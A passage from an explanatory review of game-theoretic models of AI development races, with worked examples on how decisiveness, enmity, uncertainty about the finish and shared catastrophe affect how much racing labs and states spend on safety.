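exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

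where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. As m grows, the formula approaches Armstrong's rule. (Decisiveness works here on the difference between two scores, whereas in Tullock's contest it works on the ratio of two amounts of spending, so an m of 4 does not mean the same thing in both.)

When neither state knows any capability, each chooses

s = μ / (2 × enmity × [F(μ) − F(0)])

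again with a maximum of 1. F gives the probability that a state's capability, plus or minus its luck relative to its rival, falls below a given value. The term in square brackets is therefore the chance that luck leaves the state somewhere between 0 and μ, the range in which its rival's capability must lie. Outside that range, a little more speed cannot change the result. With no luck at all the bracket equals 1, and the formula becomes Armstrong's for two teams. With a great deal of luck the bracket shrinks towards zero, and both states take full care.

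A special case, simpler than the ones that Emery-Xu and colleagues solve, makes the effect easier to see. Suppose both states know that they are equally capable. If they also choose the same safety level, each has an even chance, and a state that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4. Every race it wins in this way is worth s × enmity to it. The cost is ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

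s = 2 / (m × enmity)

with a maximum of 1. The table below compares this case with the one in which capabilities are unknown, for an enmity of 1 and, where capabilities are unknown, a μ of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning after cutting safety by 0.1 against an equal rival | Safety if both know they are equal | Safety if nobody knows any capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 1 |
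| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| No luck | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

At m = 4, two equal states with safety of 0.5 each have a payoff of 0.25, which is a half chance of winning times a half chance that the win is safe. A state that cuts its safety to 0.4 wins 60 percent of the time, but its payoff falls to 0.24. At m = 10, the same cut would raise its payoff to 0.29, so both states would keep cutting safety until it reached 0.2.

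The last column falls more slowly than the one before it, because a state that does not know whether it is far ahead, far behind or level cannot count on a small gain in speed to change the result. Noise in the outcome and ignorance of capabilities are separate sources of protection, and Emery-Xu and colleagues are careful to distinguish them. A state may know exactly how good its laboratories are and still face an uncertain search. Or it may not know whether its resources contribute to progress at all. (What happens when racers learn each other's capabilities is more complicated, and can go either way.)

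They proved that the risk of disaster always rises with decisiveness (m) when states know nobody's capability or only their own, except where the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they proved only that the risk is higher at very large m than at very small m. In their simulations of that case, the risk rose steeply with m and then dipped slightly once m passed about 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues associate a low m with a poorly understood research process, in which scientists must search a wide space of ideas for one that works. They expect a high m when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that test, a race in which each AI model is an improved version of the last is probably quite decisive, at least about who will have the next best model. This leaves open whether having the best model decides anything else.

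The main historical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues give is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and they describe American, German and Soviet scientists as still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments believed that investment would lead fairly predictably to a bomb. Secrecy and spending grew, and the Americans later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The United States entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at about the same time as decisiveness. Teller's colleagues had also calculated that the atmosphere was very unlikely to ignite, so it isn't clear that the test sacrificed safety for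 speed.

### Enmity

In the simplified formula, m and enmity appear only as a product, so halving either one has the same effect on safety. At m = 10, two equal racers with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.2, and they would choose full safety if enmity fell to 0.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar interaction in their simulations with public capabilities, where a highly decisive race could reach maximum danger even at low enmity.

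Enmity between racers can be high for two reasons. The first is that they may already be bitter rivals. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The second is that losing may do real harm because the technology is so powerful. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners on safety to build the next fighter jet, since coming second does them little harm. Doubts about what AI will bring could reduce the second kind of enmity, but would not reduce existing hostility.

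Enmity is also central to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies before learning to make them safe. If the states are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Hostility therefore affects when a lagging state takes a risk, as well as how large a risk it takes.

### A cliff in the payoffs

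*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a forum post written partly with Nuño Sempere, describes a peculiar consequence of Armstrong's rule that the highest score wins. Suppose two players with equal resources each divide them between capability and safety, and whoever puts more into capability wins. If both put in the same amount, either could win outright by moving a tiny amount from safety to capability. Its AI would become only imperceptibly more dangerous, but its chance of winning would jump, so each player wants to put slightly more into capability than the other.

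According to the post, the race to the bottom happens even if a player puts some value on the other's safe AI, as long as it prefers its own, because a player can always accept an infinitesimal loss in exchange for a finite gain. Real races are unlikely to allow such a trade, because a less capable player sometimes gets lucky and because nobody can move a billionth of a researcher's effort from one project to another.

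Once the cliff is gone, a player should move resources from safety to capability only if

(proportional fall in its chance of a safe AI) / (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < expected loss if the rival wins

The loss on the right is a fraction of what the player expects if it wins itself. When both players are equally careful, this fraction is enmity, and the inequality is the same rule that governs a racer's choice between speed and safety in general. Otherwise, the loss also depends on how careful the rival is. Suppose a player values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own. The player loses half of its expected payoff if an equally careful rival wins, and three quarters if the rival is half as careful. If the rival is twice as careful, the player loses nothing and should not cut safety at all. A player therefore has more reason to be careful the more careful its rival is,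 even when the race has no cliff.

The post works through the case of a reckless rival who is likely to win. A reader found a mistake in the algebra, and the author accepted the correction. In the corrected version, the player does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. As it adopts more of its rival's way of working, its chance of winning rises steadily to a half and its safety falls steadily to the rival's level. It should start cutting safety if its initial chance of winning is below a quarter. Racers can therefore have a reason to rush because they distrust each other's competence, even when the winner is very uncertain and there is no enmity between them. This limits the reassuring view, since leading AI developers often say that they are more careful than their competitors.

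Another reader, who had summarised the post for an AI alignment newsletter, argued that such cliffs mostly do not exist in reality, because nobody is sure who will win and because a company that comes second may still capture a lot of value. The first reason concerns decisiveness and the second concerns enmity.

### Two models of countries choosing to race or hold back

Armstrong and his successors let racers choose any safety level. Governments may face something closer to a choice between two policies, and models of that choice lead to similar conclusions. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less priority to reducing risks. If only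 one accelerates, the other's chance of developing AGI falls from a half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

Which game the countries are in then depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain to a country from accelerating while its rival holds back, is greater than c. If the gain is greater, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game, in which each still wants to accelerate if it expects the other to, but neither has a reason to accelerate if both expect restraint.

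Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 40, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. It gains 0.2 × 60, or 12. The countries race if the shared loss is 10, but they could both hold back if it is 15. If accelerating alone raised the chance to only 60 percent, the gain would be 6, and a shared loss of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. As in the other models, a weaker link between speed and winning makes restraint easier to sustain.

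The size of the prize matters in this model because the shared cost does not grow with it. If first and second place were each worth ten times as much and the shared cost stayed at 15, the countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong's result that the size of the prize makes no difference therefore holds for disasters that destroy everything the racers were competing for, but may fail for a terrible accident that leaves the winner with its winnings.

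In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would each choose to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The chance of winning follows the logistic formula, with a noise term σ equal to 1/m. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C, so a state can regard catastrophe as much worse than total defeat.

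Under their formulas, if two states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, a mutual pause is stable when C is at least 1.6, meaning that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.2 lowers the required C to 0.8. Doubling the noise has a larger effect on a state that expects its rival to race, lowering the C it needs in order to pause from 8.9 to 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but W falls to 0.7, the C required for a mutual pause is also 0.8, so giving the loser 30 percent of the winner's payoff helps about as much as doubling the noise.

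### Doubt about who wins and doubt about what winning is

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. But in their formula, the two states' chances of winning add up to 1 however large σ is, so one of them always builds superintelligence, and σ affects only how hard it is to predict which one.

Doubt about whether the technology is possible, by contrast, might lead a racer to spend less on AI altogether, but it gives no reason to devote a larger share of that spending to safety. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that anyone can build superintelligence. If nobody can, there is neither a winner nor a catastrophe. The expected gain from speed and the expected harm from carelessness are therefore both a tenth of what they would be if success were possible for certain, and the best balance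 between them stays the same. Bova and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that their results hold however remote firms think transformative AI is, so long as firms cannot earn the windfall without risking the disaster. The reasoning also applies to RAND's basic game, because the countries bear the downside of acceleration only if AGI arrives.

Uncertainty about what the winner would gain can increase safety if the danger exists either way. Suppose a powerful and risky AI will certainly arrive, but it may or may not let its owner dominate everyone else. Domination is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and if nobody dominates, each gets 0.5. If domination is certain, enmity is 1. If the chance of domination is 50%, coming first is worth 0.75 and coming second 0.25, so enmity falls to two thirds. Two equal racers at m = 4 would then raise their safety level from 0.5 to 0.75.

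## The view that an unclear finish makes racers rush

Uncertainty about what the winner gains may reduce the pressure to rush, but uncertainty about when the race ends can increase it. A racer has time to be careful if it knows that the finish is far away or that its rival can no longer catch up. A racer that doesn't know where the finish is can't be sure of either. Its lead may not last, the end may be closer than it thinks, and a rival may deploy a powerful system while the racer is still running tests. Economists and AI researchers have modeled each of these fears, though mostly in models where racers know where the finish is.

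### When a lead is safe

Some races are effectively over long before the finish. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* includes a model in which the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins a patent. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends.

Suppose the patent is worth 100, and taking one step in a period costs 5 while taking two costs 12. If the firms are level with four steps to go, both rush, taking two steps a period. They finish together after two periods with an even chance of the patent, so each expects to net 50 − 24, or 26. If one firm has four steps to go and the other has six, the one behind gives up. Even if it took two steps in the next period, it would still be one step behind, and the leader would then see that it was catching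 up. The leader slows to one step a period, spends 20 and nets 80. With a lead of only one step, the leader would still rush 54 percent of the time, in case the follower drew level before the leader could see it.

No firm in this model spends money on safety, but a leader two steps ahead clearly could. It takes four periods to do work that two tied firms would rush through in two, and it wins either way. A precaution that slows a racer without reducing its chance of winning is worth taking for even a small gain in safety. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of a race to a finishing line often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that when competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage.

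Luck makes leads less secure. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) modeled technological progress as uncertain and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race, where both firms speed up if the follower draws level. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found similar behavior in a laboratory experiment, where average effort was highest among tied players.

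A lead is worth more when the finish is closer. Suppose two labs are equally likely to make each new breakthrough, and one lab is a breakthrough ahead. If the leader needs one more to win, it will win 75 percent of the time. If it needs five more, it will win 62 percent of the time, and if it needs twenty, 56 percent. A lab that does not know how many more breakthroughs it needs cannot tell how secure its lead is.

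An insecure lead is not in itself a reason to hurry, though. If the leader pauses for safety work and its rival draws level, the leader's chance of winning falls to 50 percent. That is a drop of 25 percentage points if the finish was one breakthrough away, but only 6 if it was twenty away. A distant finish makes the lead less secure, but it also means the leader loses less by giving it up. If the leader thinks the two distances are equally likely, pausing lowers its chance of winning by about 16 points on average, and four fifths of that drop comes from the possibility that the finish is near.

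Racers may also doubt that anyone can reach the goal. The economist Choi modeled this in 1991 with a two-stage race much like the one Song and Zhao later studied, except that no firm could hide a success. A rival's success in this model is partly good news, because it suggests that the first stage is not too difficult. Suppose two firms would each have a hazard rate of 0.5 a year if the stage is solvable, but after a long, fruitless search they believe there is only a 12 percent chance that it is. If one of them announces a solution, the other's estimate of its own hazard rate rises from about 0.06 a year to 0.5. The second firm is now behind, but it may have been about to quit and now has a reason to continue.

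This result only partly supports the rushing view, because the doubt slows the race and removing the doubt speeds it up. The signal also fails when firms can hide a success, as they can in Song and Zhao's model.

### Laggards who can still win

How careful a leader can be also depends on what a desperate rival might do. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology at any time. In each period, a state may learn more about the technology. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that has mastered the technology can deploy it safely. Before then, an attempt may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hits both states. Even the state that is behind could therefore win in any period.

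A disaster costs each state 1, and losing costs it an amount equal to enmity. If the rival is waiting until it has mastered the technology, a state should deploy early when

(chance that the attempt ends the race) × (expected loss from waiting) > chance of disaster

Suppose the leader needs one more advance to master the technology and its rival needs two. Both learn at the same rate, so if both wait, the rival will win a quarter of the time. With an enmity of 0.9, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 0.675. If the rival deploys now, it has a 20 percent chance of ending the race, including an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. Deploying therefore avoids a fifth of the expected loss from waiting, or 0.135, which is more than the 0.11 expected loss from disaster, so the rival gambles. If it had first caught up with the leader, it could have deployed something equally powerful with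 only a 1 percent chance of disaster.

With an enmity of 0.3, a fifth of the expected loss from waiting is 0.045, so the state that is behind holds back. If it draws level, this figure falls to 0.03, but the danger it faces is then only 1 percent, so it becomes willing to deploy. Catching up makes the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

Stafford and his coauthors find, under a fairly wide range of assumptions, that a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a close one if enmity is high and the trailing state has technology that might work, and that the close race is more dangerous otherwise. A state so far behind that it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners tends to give up, and the danger is then often at its lowest. Higher enmity never reduces the danger in their model. It can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy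 early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

Making the technology safer can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, both hold back while one is ahead, and they use the weaker version if they draw level. Safety research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would raise the overall risk, though a large enough improvement would still lower it.

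These states can see each other's progress. In a real race, a government may overestimate its rival and invest too much in capability, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, or it may discover that it is far behind and concede.

### A finish that might be near

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied how the distance to the finish affects safety. In their model, a careful team needs W rounds to reach the finish. In each round, two teams share an income of b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize, B, which they split if they finish together. A careful team pays a safety cost, c, in every round. A careless team pays nothing and works f times as fast, but with probability d it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Its customers may also discover in any round that it is careless, and it then earns nothing from them that round.

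Teams in this model copy teams that earn more per round rather than working out their best strategy, so strategies that earn more tend to spread.

If the race is short, the final prize is worth far more per round than ordinary sales, and b and c hardly matter. Two careful teams then do better than two careless ones if

d > 1 − 1/f

but being careful spreads by copying only if

d > 1 − 1/(3f)

The 3 is the ratio of a careless team's winnings to a careful team's over two races, one against a careful rival and one against a careless rival. The careless team wins the whole prize in the first race and half in the second, for a total of 1.5 prizes. The careful team wins half a prize in the first and nothing in the second. If careless teams work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, every team would be better off if all were careful,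 but copying makes them careless.

The table shows what a team earns per round when B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and f is 1.5. A careless team has a 60 percent chance of disaster and a 10 percent chance of discovery in each round.

| Team and its rival | Short race (W = 100) | Long race (W = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, against a careful rival | 51.0 | 1.01 |
| Careless, against a careful rival | 60.9 | 0.87 |
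| Careful, against a careless rival | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Careless, against a careless rival | 30.8 | 0.80 |

A team earns more by being careless in the short race and careful in the long one, whatever its rival does. With these numbers, carelessness always earns more in races shorter than about 7,400 rounds, and care always earns more in races longer than 62,500. Between those lengths, a team does best by matching its rival.

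More competitors make short races worse. With five teams, the danger must exceed 94 percent before careful behavior spreads, because a single careless team can beat all the careful ones. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which rivals lose some or all of their earnings when a careless team has a disaster, but the thresholds in short races did not change. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less carelessness when a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

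Han and colleagues assume that every team knows W, the number of rounds in the race. Suppose instead that nobody does, and that a team thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the race will last 100 rounds and a 98 percent chance that it will last a million. The final prize is worth 100 per round in the short race and 0.01 in the long one, an average of about 2 when weighted by those chances. That is enough to make carelessness the better choice whether the rival is careful or careless. If the team knew that the race would last its expected length, about 980,000 rounds, it would be careful. With these numbers, any chance of a short race above about 1.4 percent makes carelessness the better choice against a careful rival.

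The calculation depends on teams caring about earnings per round. A team that adds up its earnings over the whole race would reach the opposite answer, because a careful team would earn about a million from sales in the long race, far more than the final prize of 10,000. But a team that discounts later income by 1 percent a round would value all those sales at only about 100 today, so the possible short race would again matter most. AI companies that have to keep raising money are probably closer to the team that discounts, though nobody has measured how much they discount later income.

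Racers therefore rush more when the finish is unclear than when they know it is distant, but not more than when they know it is near. This may explain why people disagree about the effect of an unclear finish. Someone who compares today's AI race with an ordinary, open-ended market will conclude that the uncertainty makes racers rush more, while someone who compares it with a sprint to a known goal will conclude that they rush less. If automating AI research wins the race, Amodei's statement that this automation has already begun implies that W is small.

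### Deploying before a rival does

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) starts from the standard result that waiting has value when an investment is uncertain and irreversible. Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth either 150 or 50 next year, with equal odds. A firm that invests now expects to break even, while one that waits a year can skip the project if it turns out to be worth only 50, and so expects to gain 25. If the project might instead be worth 190 or 10, the expected gain from waiting rises to 45, so greater uncertainty strengthens the reason to wait.

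A rival that may take the whole project changes this. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that racers to AGI will deploy it too early even if they expect to lose by doing so, and that the size of the possible disaster will not deter them. There are two racers. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability g the system is safe and worth Y in total, of which the second racer gets a share, z. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

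first: (1 − z)gY − (1 − g)D − I

second: zgY − (1 − g)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − g)D, is the same in both lines. When a racer compares going first with going second, it cancels out. Going first is better if

(1 − 2z)gY > I

Suppose AGI is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and goes well 80 percent of the time, and the second racer gets nothing. If a disaster costs each racer 1,000, going first is worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, and going second is worth −200. A racer that has to choose between the two will deploy. If the disaster costs 10,000 instead, the payoffs are −1,930 and −2,000, so going first is still better by 70.

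Judged on its own, without a rival, deployment would make sense only if

(1 − z)gY > I + (1 − g)D

In the first example, this means that AGI would have to be worth more than 262.5. But a racer that wants to beat its rival will deploy as soon as AGI is worth more than 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the cost of disaster doubles to 2,000, the top of the range rises to 512.5 and the bottom stays where it is, so there are more cases in which racers deploy at an expected loss. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, shows that the range exists whenever D is greater than Iz/((1 − 2z)(1 − g)). If the second racer gets nothing, any possible disaster is enough. (Tan's own paper prints a different condition, which does not follow from the two thresholds.)

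Uncertainty about the prize has almost no effect on this result. Tan lets the value of AGI fluctuate randomly over time, but notes that the amount of fluctuation appears in neither threshold. The model therefore describes how fear of a rival can override the usual reason to wait, and provides no evidence that a more uncertain prize makes racers hurry more.

The result depends on the belief that the rival is about to deploy. The comparison leaves out the case in which neither racer deploys, which in the example would be worth 0 to each, compared with −130 or −200. Tan justifies this omission by arguing that the race is already under way and that each racer should take the other's acceleration as given. RAND's model, in which two countries can hold back if the shared loss is large enough, describes the choice before a race begins.

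The size of the disaster matters to a racer that is unsure whether its rival will deploy. If the rival will deploy with probability q, holding back has an average payoff of −200q, which is better than the −130 from deploying if q is below 65 percent. If the disaster is a loss of 10,000, holding back is better unless q is above 96.5 percent. A worse disaster therefore favors holding back unless the rival is almost certain to deploy.

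The rival's timing also matters. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but the comparison gives both racers the same chance of success, as if they would deploy at the same moment. Suppose the rival is certain to deploy but needs another year, by which time it will have a 90 percent chance of success. Going second is then worth −100, so even a racer that expects to lose the race should let its rival win.

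Tan also assumes that the second racer gets almost nothing. The table keeps the other numbers from the first example and varies that share.

| Share for second place | Racer deploys to beat its rival if AGI is worth more than | Deployment is worthwhile on its own if AGI is worth more than | With AGI worth 100, racer holds back if the chance of its rival deploying is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 262.5 | 65% |
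| 20% | 20.8 | 328 | 79% |
| 40% | 62.5 | 437.5 | 96% |

Sharing the prize has little effect if the rival is certain to deploy. The suicide region disappears only when the second racer gets about 49 percent, because below that share going first is worth slightly more, and a racer will accept any risk of disaster for that small advantage. Armstrong's model has a similar cliff, where a team could win outright by being a fraction faster. Sharing matters much more when the rival might not deploy. For example, a racer that thinks there is a 75 percent chance of its rival deploying would deploy if second place got nothing, but would hold back if second place got 20 percent.

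Tan argues that the second lab to reach AGI would get a share near zero because AGI would let the first mover dominate every field, from research to warfare. The evidence does not settle this prediction. If Chinese labs can copy American models, or if nuclear weapons protect a country that comes second, the share could be large. Tan also points to OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI. This may show that labs are neglecting safety, but it is of little help in estimating the second lab's share.

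In the model, racers have a stronger reason to rush when they distrust each other's safety work. Suppose a racer gives itself an 80 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival 75 percent. Going first then has an additional benefit, equal to the cost of disaster multiplied by the difference between the two chances. If the disaster costs 1,000, this benefit is 50, five times the cost of deployment, so the racer would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let its rival deploy one. Here a larger disaster makes the rush worse, and both racers can reason this way, since each may think it is the more careful. Tan attributes this attitude to Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all of whom have justified competing partly by pointing to less responsible rivals.

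A penalty that falls only on the racer that deploys does not cancel out. Tan proposes that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To make a racer take full account of the harm to both sides, the penalty would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a disaster. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still raise the value at which a racer deploys.

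Tan expects a limited AI disaster to do less than many people hope. It might convince both racers that a larger one would be terrible, but the harm would still cancel out, and a racer that thought itself safer than its rival would hurry more. This prediction again assumes each racer is sure the other will deploy, and a frightening accident could well change that belief.

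## The view that a shared disaster will restrain racers

Tan's racers ignore the disaster because each expects its rival to deploy anyway. A racer whose own restraint can prevent or delay the disaster has a selfish reason to hold back, even if it does not know where the race ends. *Racing to Ruin* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Both men described a preference for restraint that depends on what rivals do, and several recent models examine when such a preference is enough to hold racers back.

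### A race that never ends

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about their own profits. Their race has no finish line, so neither can win. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its flow of profit grows at a rate α while it races and shrinks at a rate β while its rival races. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at a rate of α − β when both race.

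Safety research moves the danger line forward at a constant speed, g, which is slower than a racing firm advances. There is no risk while the more capable firm, the leader, is at or behind the line. Once the leader crosses it, both firms face a hazard of disaster, which can rise as the leader moves further past the line. Only the leader's capability affects this hazard. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

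If two firms start level at the danger line, they can pace, which means moving along it together at speed g with no risk. Or they can race, and watch the hazard climb. Fudenberg and Koh sum up that changing hazard in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make the race worth exactly as much to a firm as it is with the real, changing one. For each unit of current profit, a firm's future is then worth

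pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

where r is the interest rate. Growth makes the future worth more, and the hazard adds to the interest rate as it does in the patent race.

Pacing together is therefore better if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that both firms give up by slowing down. Below that value, pacing cannot last, because either firm could race and guarantee itself at least the racing payoff.

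The cutoff is higher for a firm that slows down alone. Dropping from full speed to g reduces its growth by (1 − g)α. If its rival slowed too, the firm would regain (1 − g)β, because the rival would take less of its business. So if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The danger is high enough that neither firm wants to race if its rival paces, but too low for either to pace if its rival races. A simpler model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three regions, with cutoffs at risks of about 52 and 92 percent.

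### Why slowing down alone fails

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is ½. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, so both equilibria exist. The paper gives no unit of time. If the unit is a decade, racing raises a firm's profit by about 20 percent a year, and a racing rival lowers it by about 10 percent. The hazard rises from zero to about 3 percent a year after one year of racing and about 10 percent after three.

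If both firms pace, each firm's future is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit. If both race, it is worth 0.345, and the chance of disaster is 33 percent within five years and 80 percent within ten. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can necessarily bring that about by slowing down.

Suppose one firm is at the danger line and the other is a year's full-speed work behind. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up after two years. Those two years are free of danger, and the leader's profits stay flat. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, but without its original lead. Slowing down first is worth 0.3396 to the leader, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start.

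If the follower had stopped racing once it caught up, the same slowdown would have been worth 0.370. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do once they are level and neither can reduce the danger alone.

Fudenberg and Koh describe two ways firms can sustain pacing. In one, the leader waits at the line, the follower catches up, and both then pace because each prefers it. In the other, both pace from the start, and each will race forever if the other breaks away. The second way works whenever racing remains a credible threat and pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Both require each firm to see what the other is doing, and hidden progress can make pacing impossible to sustain.

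Firms that cooperate out of self-interest do not always make the safest choice. If two firms are patient enough and the hazard is moderate, both can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the danger line than by pacing.

### Starting late

Restraint is harder once the leader is well past the danger line. In this model, existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up, so a pause means years of lost growth with some risk in each year. In the example, if two equally advanced firms are one year of full-speed work past the line, pausing together until safety catches up is worth 0.35 and racing is worth 0.29. The two options are worth the same at about six and a half years past the line. Beyond that, both firms race, even though they would have paced if they had started at the line.

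*Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, assumes the opposite, that danger comes only from developing more capable systems and so ends as soon as development stops. This makes a late pause much more attractive. AI probably carries both kinds of danger, as in Gan's model.

Abraham and colleagues extended their game between two countries to a race with both profits along the way and a final prize. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, each country earns an income that depends on how fast it develops. Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 12 and adds a shared loss of 10, so the countries would race if AGI were certain to arrive at once. If AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, they can both hold back as long as careful development earns just over 0.2 more a round than accelerating alone. But if accelerating earns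 1 more a round, they can both hold back only if the shared loss is above 21. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, current earnings matter more than the prize, as in the long races that Han and colleagues studied. This helps safety only if customers or investors reward care.

### Two states considering a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In their model a state with a capability lead of Δ wins with probability

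1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

if both states race or both pause. With σ, the noise in the outcome, at 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives the stronger state a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.2 gives it 88 percent. Racing while the other state pauses adds 0.15 to a state's score, at the price of a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins.

A state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

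where C is again the cost of a catastrophe and W the winner's advantage. A larger W makes racing more tempting, and a larger σ makes it less so for two evenly matched states. The table applies their formulas to a race with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Lead of the stronger state | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
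| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | The stronger state pauses and the weaker one races |

When the states are level, the outcome depends on trust over a wide range of costs. When the gap is large, the weaker state is the obstacle to a pause. At a lead of 0.2, it has only a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause, and racing alone would raise this to 38 percent. It agrees to pause only once C reaches 3.6. Doubling σ would lower this threshold to 1.6, and cutting W to 0.7 would lower it to 2.2.

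A "pause" in this model is less drastic than a ban. If both states pause, one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence. A state that agreed to a permanent moratorium would also give up its chance of getting superintelligence, so we cannot infer from the thresholds when it would sign.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These are weak evidence that C has risen enough, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023 and their companies went on building more capable systems. C is also measured relative to the value of winning, so it may not rise if governments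 expect greater benefits from superintelligence as well as greater harm.

### Restraint as a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that if both are true, the race is too dangerous to be worth entering.

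The first danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the project's data centers before the project was finished. The rival might not attack if it failed to see why superintelligence mattered, but then it would not be racing either. It might not notice the project, but so much construction would be hard to hide. It might also hold back because it expected to win, but this implies a very close race, with no spare time for safety.

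A country that avoided war could still lose control of its system. Gradual progress would give rivals time to keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. If the country did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies. The United States could therefore lose its democracy even if it won the race.

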